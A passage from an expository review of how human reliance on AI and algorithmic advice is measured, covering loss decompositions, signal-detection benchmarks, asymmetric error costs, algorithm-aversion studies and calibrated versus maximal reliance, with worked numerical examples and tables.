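| Reject 10 at random | 66 | 27 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Reject 20 at random | 62 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| Reject the foreign-income cases and 20 others | 67.5 | 11.25 | 21.25 | 12.5 | 0 |

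Rejecting 20 at random gives exactly the right reliance level but the worst score in the table. Even the best policy results in 15 over-reliance errors and 5 under-reliance errors by the outcome standard.

Guo and colleagues measure losses in terms of payoff because a large departure from the right level of reliance can be harmless. For example, if the person and the AI are both guessing, every level of reliance gives the same expected score.

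The split shows which kind of loss lowered the score, but not necessarily what caused it. An officer who accepts every recommendation has no discrimination loss, because they never reject the wrong cases. But they may be accepting everything because the foreign-income cases look like all the others. Telling this officer to reject 20 recommendations would lower the score from 70 to 62. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

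The rational benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different. Each case then appears in the data with only one true answer, so researchers who calculate the benchmark directly from their data are in effect assuming that the rational decision-maker knows every answer in advance. In the example, this decision-maker would accept exactly the 70 right recommendations and score 100, so people would again be graded by outcome. Guo and colleagues therefore treat this calculation as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, so that the rational decision-maker knows only how often each party is right within a group. They test the grouping on data they had set aside.

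### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-known experiments. They used the upper bound for their main results and report that their conclusions held when they grouped cases.

In the first experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with varying amounts of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their actual performance in almost every comparison. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than this baseline, so even perfect use of the participants' own judgments would have added little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

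They also found that telling participants the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, while the reliance losses were similar. This is a little surprising because a single accuracy figure can't show which reviews the AI gets wrong. But the figure may help people decide how sure of their own answer they need to be before they overrule the AI.

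Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve results further. The experimenters suspected that explanations caused over-reliance, because they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than the benchmark required, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, and participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain. General warnings against trusting the AI would therefore not have addressed the main problem.

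In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment from the start, and others made their own prediction first. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Reanalyzing the data, Guo and colleagues found a smaller reliance loss among those who predicted first, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first seems to have brought people closer to the right level of reliance without helping them recognize when the AI was better.

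### The signal-detection benchmark

Psychologists who study alarms and diagnostic aids use a benchmark that needs much less data. It comes from signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell two situations apart and how readily they say "yes".

Imagine an inspector looking for cracks in metal parts. Each part gives the inspector some impression of being cracked, and the inspector says "yes" when the impression is stronger than a chosen cut-off. Cracked parts give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, measured in standard deviations:

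d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of cracked parts that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound parts that get one. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. An inspector with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

Suppose that a person and an automated aid err independently and that the aid reports how strong its evidence is. If the person gives each source the proper weight, the best possible sensitivity is

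d′combined = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

In yes-or-no decisions, squared sensitivities (d′) add the way precisions do in numerical estimates. A person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 can together reach a d′ of about 3.6.

Many aids say only "yes" or "no". The person should then move the cut-off after each answer, so that it takes strong evidence to overrule the aid. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later study, gives the best cut-off when both kinds of error cost the same:

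c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′person

Here p is the probability of a signal given the aid's answer, and c* is the distance from the neutral cut-off. If signals are as common as non-signals, an aid with a d′ of 3 is right 93% of the time. After it says "yes", a person with a d′ of 2 should lower the cut-off by 1.3 standard deviations. The person and the aid together can then reach a sensitivity of about 3.3 at best.

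Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared these ideals with what people do. Across three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images of random blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The main colour made up 52% of the dots on average. Participants worked partly alone and partly with an aid, which they knew from the instructions was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence. Participants learned after every image whether they had been right. The last three rows of this table are calculated for a person with a d′ of 2, close to the participants' unaided level.

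| Way of deciding | Right answers per 100 |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 84 |
| Participants with the aid | 90 |
| Always following the aid | 93 |
| Best use of a yes-or-no aid | 95 |
| Best use of an aid that shows its strength of evidence | 96 |

The aid helped, but most participants would have done better by copying it. Pooling the three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley found that participants' average sensitivity was 1.00 below the ideal for an aid that shows its evidence, 0.69 below the ideal for a yes-or-no aid, and 0.29 below what they would have reached by following either the aid or their own judgment, whichever was better. Participants who saw the strength of the aid's evidence did no better than those who saw only its answer.

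Participants moved their cut-offs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. A person with a d′ of 2 disagrees with this aid on about a fifth of images, and the aid is right in 72% of those disagreements. With the best cut-offs, the person would accept the aid's answer in 83% of disagreements. With cut-offs like the participants', the person would accept it in about half of them, and only 45% of the rejections would be right. By this benchmark, participants relied on the aid too little.

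Another model fitted the data equally well. In it, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however strong their own evidence is. The share can differ between people, from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley think this model less plausible because it implies that people have no common tendency. Which model is right matters for training. Someone whose cut-offs move too little already overrules the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, and only needs to require stronger evidence before doing so. But if people defer at random, they aren't using their evidence to decide when to overrule the aid.

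By design, the aid's evidence was independent of the participants' errors, so the ideal was attainable in principle. That ideal would be too demanding for people who, like the radiologists in the previous section, look at the same image as the AI and share some of its errors. The participants practised with the aid on only 50 images and were paid the same however well they did. A points system in the third experiment made no clear difference.

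Later studies suggest the shortfall depends on the quality of the aid. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) found that people used an aid almost optimally when its accuracy was close to chance, and very inefficiently when it was reliable. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, explains why this comparison can mislead. The best way to use an almost worthless aid is to ignore it, so people who underuse every aid will look nearly perfect with a bad one. In the thesis, people still performed better with aids that were 85% or 96% reliable than with one that was 60% reliable. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, again found performance consistently below the ideal.

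### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far every wrong decision has counted the same. If missing a disease is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the best reliance level can change completely, even when the doctor and the AI are as accurate as before.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability of disease after taking both opinions into account. Ordering the test has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not ordering it has an expected cost of pM. The doctor should therefore order the test when

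p > F / (F + M)

With equal costs the threshold is one half. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, it is 20%.

In another hypothetical set of 100 disagreements, the AI is right 70 times. In 50 of them, only the AI recommends the test, and in the other 50, only the doctor favors it. The AI is right in 35 of each group. The probability of disease is therefore 70% when only the AI recommends the test and 30% when only the doctor favors it. Both are above 20%, so the doctor should order the test every time.

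| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 4 | Reliance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 15 | 15 | 75 | 1.0 |
| Test if either says so | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |

The better policy reduces the total harm by a third, even though it gets only 50 decisions right instead of 70 and 35 of its decisions would count as under-reliance errors if graded by outcome. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 33%, and the doctor should follow the AI every time. That stops being the better policy once a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad.

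When one kind of error is worse than the other, a manager using a numerical forecast should change how much stock to order, but not how much weight to give the algorithm. A doctor can only accept or reject the AI's recommendation, so the difference in harm has to affect which recommendations the doctor accepts. The doctor also needs to know whether the AI's recommendations already account for that difference. Developers can tune an AI to catch almost every case, which makes its "no" strong evidence. A doctor who overrules that "no" just because misses are so harmful may be counting the same harm twice.

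In signal-detection terms, a higher cost of misses lowers both cut-offs by ln(M/F)/d′person. With a cost ratio of 4 and a d′ of 2, they fall by 0.7 standard deviations, so the cut-off needs to rise only about half as much after a "no" from the aid. Bartlett and McCarley note that people usually adjust their cut-offs too little when payoffs or the frequency of signals change, a tendency researchers call "sluggish beta".

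### What outcome grading is good for

Grading by outcome is easier because a researcher needs only the initial decision, the advice, the final decision and the right answer, and doesn't have to estimate what a rational person would have known.

It also measures discrimination well if researchers report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. The officer who rejected the 20 foreign-income cases accepted 93% of the AI's right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, a difference of 43 percentage points. An officer who rejects cases at random accepts both kinds equally often, so the difference is zero at any reliance level. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* makes a similar separation with two signal-detection measures, d′ for how well participants distinguish right from wrong automated advice and another for their tendency to agree with it.

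Neither the difference nor d′ measures whether the person accepts the right amount of advice overall. An officer who accepts everything and one who rejects everything both score zero on the difference, but the first gets 70 decisions right and the second gets 30. To judge which officer does better, researchers need to know how often the AI is right when it and the officer disagree, and how much harm each kind of error does.

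This distinction matters when researchers test explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised outcome-graded appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. A combined score of this kind can rise simply because people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right. The opposite happens when an intervention makes people more sceptical. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) notes that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see or accept advice, reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

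The two ways of grading reliance agree when people can check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that labels a maze solvable and highlights the path. Anyone can follow the path to see whether it works, so accepting a bad path is a mistake by either standard. They argue that explanations improve decisions only when they make such checking easier. In a table of 29 published comparisons, they list five in which the explanation allowed checking, and in all five, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 others there was no such benefit, and in the remaining three, people did as well without the explanations. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, so the pattern is only suggestive. People cannot check predictions of loan default or re-arrest in this way, and for these a good strategy will often have a bad outcome.

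People who always recognize correct advice can still make poor decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right, and they decide for themselves when it is wrong. The AI's help raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, so researchers should also report the accuracy of the final decisions.

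Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report it. Over-reliance is reported in 13 studies, under-reliance in 8, relative AI reliance in 10 and relative self-reliance in 9. All four measures depend on whether decisions turned out to be right, and none of the common measures in the review compares people with the best strategy available to them. In 20 of the studies, participants made a decision before seeing the advice, so researchers would have much of the data they need for that comparison. At least five studies report over-reliance but not under-reliance, so by their measure the second officer would improve by rejecting 20 recommendations at random instead of 10.

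## The benchmarks behind the claim that people are averse to algorithms

Researchers who study numerical advice have often judged people by one of three simple benchmarks instead of calculating the best weight. Under the first, a person should adopt the forecast of the more accurate source. Under the second, they should give an algorithm's advice the same weight as identical advice from a person. Under the third, they should move halfway towards the advice. Each benchmark is right under certain conditions. Some of the disagreement over whether people are averse to algorithms comes from using a benchmark where its conditions don't hold, or from comparing results based on different benchmarks.

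### Adopting the more accurate source

The first benchmark assumes either that people must choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's, or that their own forecast adds nothing to the algorithm's. Dietvorst and colleagues used it in five studies, all of which forced people to choose.

In the first study, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School played admissions officers. They saw eight pieces of information about each business-school applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how the applicant had later ranked among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kinds of data and assigned participants at random to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the results. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to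 use their own forecasts or the model's for ten paid rounds, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

In the paid rounds, the model's forecasts missed by 22.1 percentiles on average and the participants' by 26.6. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model's forecasts and $1.38 by choosing their own. Those who had watched the model make its forecasts were still much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Seeing their own larger errors didn't significantly reduce participants' willingness to choose their own forecasts.

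The pattern recurred when the model's advantage was larger. In two online studies, 410 and 1,036 participants ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. In the larger study, participants' rankings were off by 8.3 ranks on average and the model's by 4.3. The pattern also recurred among 354 people who chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so pride in one's own work can't fully explain it.

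Some participants had good evidence for choosing their own forecasts, because they happened to beat the model during practice. That was true of 131 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, and of 29 of the 90 in the first study, where 15 applicants were too few to reveal a modest difference reliably. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the comparison without these people. In three of the four studies that allowed it, the rest were still significantly less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform.

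Full adoption is the right standard for this choice. Participants had to use one source for every case, so they should have chosen the model if it would probably earn them more, even if it was only slightly better. A manager in the same position would choose between an error variance of 400 and one of 100. The correlation between the errors doesn't matter, because only one forecast counts. Private information about particular cases doesn't help either, because participants chose before seeing any of them.

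Practice didn't help participants much. In the second study, all 206 participants practised alongside the model. Their average error was 29.1 percentiles in practice and 28.6 in the paid rounds, while the model's was 22.6 both times. Participants also received no feedback in the paid rounds. They could still have hoped to improve, because they rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice.

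The standard changes once people can combine their own forecast with the model's. If errors are unbiased and roughly normal, the average errors in the first study imply that full adoption would have been best only at an error correlation of 0.83 or more. If the errors were independent, the best blend would have given the model a weight of 0.59 and had a typical error 23% smaller than the model's. A participant who used that blend would have been the most accurate forecaster in the study, but would have counted as averse to the algorithm under a standard of full adoption.

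*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same three researchers, lists several kinds of evidence of aversion. One is Sanders and Manrodt's 2003 survey of 240 firms, in which many firms didn't use algorithms to forecast and those that did made fewer errors. Another is the finding that people give more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms'. The survey is evidence against ignoring algorithms, but it can't show how much weight they should get. The paper also found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. Some of those who reject an algorithm in a forced choice may therefore object mainly to giving up all influence over the forecast.

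According to *Expertise credibility of system forecasts and integration methods* (2017), experts who adjusted a system's forecasts were more accurate than the system alone when they had relatively high expertise, the system had low credibility and its forecasts needed strong correction. In those conditions, an expert who adopted the forecasts unchanged would have met the first benchmark only by mistaking a weak system for a strong one.

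### Treating an algorithm like a person

The second benchmark compares how much weight people give the same advice when it comes from different sources, so it doesn't require knowing the best weight. *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) gave two groups identical forecasts of stock prices, telling one that they came from a human expert and the other that they came from a statistical method. The group told that the forecasts came from an expert gave them more weight. *Do patients trust computers?* (Promberger and Baron, 2006) asked people to imagine deciding whether to have an operation. They were more likely to follow a physician's recommendation than a computer program's.

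Logg and colleagues used a similar method and found the opposite. This table gives the average weights from four of their experiments:

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight when labelled human | Weight when labelled algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' places in the next music chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one person would like another on a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
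| The photograph again, with university participants | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues showed the materials of the dating experiment to 119 other researchers, recruited mainly through a professional society for the study of judgment. On average, they predicted that participants would give the human-labelled advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm-labelled advice, but participants gave it 0.11 less.

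Because the experimenters randomized the label, it must have caused the difference in weight. It is less clear whether the difference was a mistake. The advice was equally accurate under both labels, so in hindsight the same weight would have served both groups best. But participants knew only the number and the label, and people can reasonably infer something about accuracy from a label. For example, the manager should give a sales prediction of 240 a weight of 0.5 if it comes from a colleague who predicts no better than the manager does, but 0.8 if it comes from the algorithm.

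Equally accurate forecasts can deserve different weights. Suppose a consultant and the algorithm both have a typical error of 10 units. The consultant has read the same sales reports as the manager, so the consultant's and manager's errors have a correlation of 0.5, while the algorithm's errors are independent of the manager's. The manager should then give the consultant's forecast a weight of 1 and the algorithm's only 0.8. An experimenter who compared the two weights would wrongly conclude that a manager who used both forecasts optimally was averse to algorithms.

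Giving two sources different weights is therefore an error only if the person believes that both are equally accurate and share the person's errors to the same extent, or believes otherwise without good reason. Equal weights don't prove good judgment either, because a manager who gives every source a weight of 0.1 treats them equally but wastes nearly all the advice.

Logg and colleagues saw part of this problem. They objected to studies that compare an algorithm with a doctor, because "the normative standard for how a single expert should be weighted is unclear". Without that standard, we can't tell whether preferring the doctor is a mistake. They therefore held the quality of the advice constant, but this doesn't remove differences in what participants believed about its source.

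The benchmark works better when people know how well each source has performed. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) concluded that people always prefer human medical providers to AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined that study in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* and found that this was true only when the two had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred it. Preferring an equally accurate human does violate equal treatment, although a patient might still expect a human to notice something unusual about their case.

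### Mistaken beliefs or dislike

People may underuse algorithms because they underestimate them or because they dislike them. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapts an economic model of gender discrimination to separate these causes. In the model, an evaluator judges a piece of work after learning who produced it and getting an imperfect impression of its quality. The bias against algorithms is

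bias = s × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

Here s is the share of the judgment that depends on prior beliefs, which falls as the evaluator sees quality more clearly. Suppose an evaluator believes that human work is 2 points better than an algorithm's. This belief lowers the rating of the algorithm's work by 1 point when the work is hard to check and s is 0.5, but by only 0.2 points when the work is easy to check and s is 0.1. A dislike of algorithms worth 1 point lowers the rating by 1 point in both cases. The part of the aversion that disappears when people can see the quality for themselves therefore came from beliefs, and the rest came from dislike.

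Antoniou tested this with 349 people in the United Kingdom. Each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned 50 pence for each correct judgment. Some participants read that economists had supplied the answers, others read that AI chatbots had, and a control group learned nothing about the source. The answers did not vary with the stated source. Half of the participants judged questions with clear mathematical answers, and the rest judged questions that involved policy or opinion. Antoniou scored each person by subtracting the number of answers they called incorrect from the number they called correct.

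These scores didn't differ significantly between the human and chatbot labels for either kind of question. The result is evidence against a large bias, but the study could have missed a smaller one, since fewer than 70 people judged each combination of label and question type. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou also tested whether the scores were equivalent, but counted any difference smaller than 1.5 as negligible. Changing one verdict moves the score by 2, so a bias that changed the verdict on one answer in seven would have counted as negligible.

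We can apply the same reasoning to weights. If a manager gives a consultant's advice a weight of 0.8 and an equally accurate algorithm's advice 0.6, someone could show the manager both track records. If the gap closes, the manager had underestimated the algorithm. If it remains, the manager may dislike the algorithm, but may also think that the algorithm shares more or fewer of the manager's own errors than the consultant does. Antoniou's model doesn't include this second possibility.

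Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the model and themselves to be. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected about 16 and 9, so their estimate for the model was more accurate but still too high.

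They also still expected the model to do better than they would. Among participants who believed the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% of those who hadn't watched it chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Almost half of the second group therefore bet against the model even though they thought it more likely to be exactly right. Participants reported their beliefs after choosing, so any wish to justify betting against the model should have made them rate it lower.

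Forecasts that missed by a few ranks also earned something, so earnings didn't depend only on the number of perfect forecasts. Still, mistaken beliefs about accuracy don't seem to explain all of these choices. Many participants may have disliked betting on a forecaster they had seen fail. Others were equally confident in both forecasters, and most of them chose the human, which by their own beliefs cost them nothing.

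Disliking algorithmic advice can be rational. Promberger and Baron's participants expected to feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they decided against it, and a patient may reasonably care about that feeling as well as the outcome. A manager forecasting for an employer has less justification, because the employer bears the loss in accuracy.

### Moving halfway

The third benchmark comes from research on advice between people. According to Logg and colleagues, someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen individual should average the two estimates to be as accurate as possible. People usually move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice.

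The rule depends on symmetry. If the person and the advisor come from the same group and nothing suggests that either is better, neither estimate deserves more weight. This holds even if the group's members differ in skill, as long as they must all use the same weight, because each member is as likely to give advice as to receive it. A member with good evidence of being better than the others should move less than halfway towards the advice.

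The symmetry disappears when the advisor is an algorithm with half the manager's typical error, which deserves a weight of at least one half. It also disappears when the advice is an average of many people's estimates, as in the experiment by Logg and colleagues. Some of its 671 participants learned that the advice came from a person chosen at random from 314 earlier participants, and the others learned that it came from an algorithm based on all 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, while the researchers took the correct weights to be 0.5 and 1.

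The standard of 1 is almost exactly right. When 315 people are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated, the best estimate is the plain average of all 315, so for any one of them, the average of the other 314 deserves a weight of 314/315, or 0.997. This is true for any correlation short of a perfect one.

These participants appreciated the algorithm if the benchmark is equal treatment, but compared with the most accurate weights, they underused its advice more than the single person's. Suppose that everyone's errors are independent and each guess has an error variance of 1. Giving the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 results in an error variance of 0.64, when 0.50 was possible. Giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 results in 0.44, when 0.003 was possible. Participants ended up more accurate with the algorithm, but misweighting its advice added about three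 times as much error variance as misweighting the person's. They may have had some excuse, because they knew only that the algorithm was "based on" the earlier estimates, not that it averaged them.

### Professionals who took less advice

Expertise can justify giving advice little weight. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals in American national security with 301 members of the public, who made forecasts for their jobs less often. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probabilities of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these events was the average forecast from a public forecasting tournament, labelled as coming from either forecasters or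 an algorithm.

The public gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labeled as coming from people. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 0.3 typical in research on advice. The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate with the human label, but the professionals' were significantly less accurate than the public's with the algorithm label. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring advice hurt the professionals' accuracy.

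If errors are independent, a weight of 0.3 on the advice is right for someone whose typical error is about two-thirds of the advice's. The professionals' results give no sign that they were that much better than a tournament's average forecast. But three events are very few to judge anyone by, and the advice did badly on one of them, giving a 12% probability to the cyber sanctions, which were imposed two days before the deadline.

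Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to an event happening and not happening. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The advice scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42 on the three events, an average of 0.68. A person who adopted it in full would therefore have done worse than one who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.50. The professionals may well have relied on advice too little, but their accuracy on three events is weak evidence of that, for the same reason that outcomes are a poor way to grade a single decision to accept or reject advice.

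### One manager judged by every benchmark

The manager in the earlier example gave the algorithm a weight of 0.6 and usually gives human advisors 0.3. The last two columns of this table show the error variance that would result from always using the weight in the second column.

| Benchmark | Weight required | Verdict on 0.6 | Error variance if ρ = 0 | Error variance if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
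| Adopt the more accurate source | 1 | Averse | 100 | 100 |
| Same weight as human advisors | 0.3 | Appreciative | 205 | 247 |
| Move halfway | 0.5 | Over-reliant | 125 | 175 |
| Best weight if ρ = 0 | 0.8 | Under-reliant | 80 | 112 |
| Best weight if ρ = 0.5 | 1 | Under-reliant | 100 | 100 |
| None (the manager's own choice) | 0.6 | – | 100 | 148 |

Under the second benchmark, whether a given response to the algorithm counts as aversion depends entirely on how much weight the manager gives human advisors. If that weight were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the same response would count as aversion.

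If the errors are independent, the charge of aversion is unfounded, because fully adopting the algorithm's advice would be no more accurate. If the correlation is 0.5, the charge is fair, because the typical error is 12.2 units instead of the 10 under full adoption, and that difference is large enough to matter. In both cases, the forecasts would get worse if people moved only halfway toward the advice to correct their supposed over-reliance.

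### Where the charge of aversion holds

Researchers who expect people to adopt the better forecast can reply that this crude standard is often nearly right. When an algorithm is much more accurate than a person, adopting its forecast adds little error even if a blend would be better. In the larger airline study, the average errors imply that the best weight on the model's forecast was 0.79 if the model's and people's errors were independent, and 1 if their correlation was 0.52 or higher. Unless the errors were negatively correlated, full adoption would have given a typical error at most 13% above that of the best blend, and moving halfway would have given a larger error than full adoption.

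The reply is also persuasive for the admissions task, where the model's advantage was smaller. The participants saw the same data as the model and knew nothing else about the applicants. If the model used those data as well as possible, the participants' forecasts could differ from the model's only by noise. The correlation between their errors and the model's would then be exactly 0.83, the level at which a person's own estimate deserves no weight. The model probably missed a few patterns that a person could see, but the participants' forecasts correlated at only 0.16 with the applicants' actual results, compared with 0.53 for the model's. People could contribute more in the airline task, because they saw each state's name. Someone who knew that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports could have improved on the model's forecast for Georgia.

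People also sometimes give advice so little weight that they couldn't defend it. If errors are independent, a weight of 0.34 on the average of 314 people's estimates is right only for someone whose own error variance is about half that of the average. Very few of the 315 participants could have been that accurate, and the typical participant certainly wasn't.

These results show that people often rely on algorithms too little, but not that they distrust algorithms in particular, since they also underuse advice from people. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline choice with 403 new participants, none of whom had seen any forecasts. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and in the other, 66% chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm. The difference was that people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's.

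## Is the target maximal reliance or calibrated reliance?

A company whose staff underuse an accurate algorithm could tell them to adopt its output every time. This policy, called maximal reliance, requires no judgment about individual cases once tests have shown that the algorithm is more accurate than the staff on average. Under calibrated reliance, people instead give the algorithm's output as much weight as the evidence about the algorithm, themselves and the case justifies.

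### What calibrated reliance means

Reliance is calibrated if the person has accurate beliefs about both sources and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss given those beliefs. Beliefs are accurate when they match frequencies. If a loan officer thinks the algorithm has an 80% chance of being right on each of a group of applications that look alike to the officer, it should be right on about 80% of them. The officer doesn't have to notice every difference between applications, but their beliefs must be accurate for the groups they can tell apart.

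Whether an algorithm's probabilities are calibrated is a separate question from whether people rely on it well. Its probabilities are calibrated if, for example, borrowers repay 90% of the loans that it gives a 90% chance of repayment. A loan officer may still ignore those probabilities. Another officer may know that borrowers repay only 70% of the loans that an overconfident algorithm rates at 90%, and use it well by adjusting for that. And if 90% of all borrowers repay, an algorithm that rates every loan at 90% is calibrated but doesn't help an officer choose between applicants.

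Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour that should also depend on the person's own ability. Suppose two managers know that an algorithm's typical error is 10 units. One manager's typical error is 20 units and the other's is 5, and all the errors are independent. They should trust the algorithm equally, but the first should give it a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2.

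### The argument for calibrated reliance

The argument has three premises:

1. The aim is to make good decisions, and using the algorithm matters only as a means to that.
2. The person has some information that the algorithm lacks, or makes some errors that it doesn't share.
3. The person can act on this well enough to improve the decisions.

If all three are true, a person who always adopts the algorithm's output gives up some accuracy.

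A company might get better decisions by setting a target for how often its staff follow the algorithm, because it can measure that today, while it may take years to learn whether their decisions were good. Officers who are free to overrule the algorithm can also do so to favour a friend and claim they were using their judgment, and even honest officers may treat identical applicants differently.

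These are good reasons for a strict rule in some workplaces, but they support using the advice only as a means to honest and consistent decisions. How often people use the advice is also a poor measure of success. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, a company that rewarded acceptance would promote the officer who accepted everything and got 70 decisions right over the officer who overruled the AI on the 20 foreign-income applications and got 80 right.

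### When the algorithm is far more accurate

The second premise can be false, or it can be true but make no practical difference. The manager's forecast should get no weight once the correlation between the manager's errors and the algorithm's reaches the ratio of the algorithm's typical error to the manager's. That ratio shrinks as the algorithm improves, so a lower correlation is enough.

The same thing happens in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of questions and a person on 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on 206 of every 1,000 questions, and the AI is right on 198 of those. Someone who overrode the AI on only the other 8 would raise accuracy from 99% to 99.8%, the largest possible gain.

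When an algorithm is this much better than the person, the person's contribution is negligible. This is consistent with calibrated reliance as a standard, because anyone with accurate beliefs about the algorithm would follow it always or almost always.

A person can still add something useful when their average accuracy is much lower than an algorithm's. Donahue and colleagues give examples with two equally common types of case. In both, the person's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5. In the first example, the person's losses on the two types are 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8. If the person has a quarter of the influence on the first type and three quarters on the second, the average loss is 0.45, better than the algorithm alone. In the second example, the person's losses are 1 and 0.5, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The same division of influence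 now gives an average loss of 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. How much the person can add depends on how sharply their strengths differ from the algorithm's, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

### Do people improve on the algorithm in practice?

Research comparing clinical and statistical prediction gives the oldest reason to doubt that people can act on what they know. Meehl asked whether a clinician's judgment predicts better than a formula using the same evidence. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that, depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of them and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though one might expect an interview to help them notice what a formula misses.

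Those comparisons mostly show whether to use the person alone or the formula alone. They are less informative about a person who has seen the formula's prediction and may overrule it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who could overrule the formula found too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

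| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

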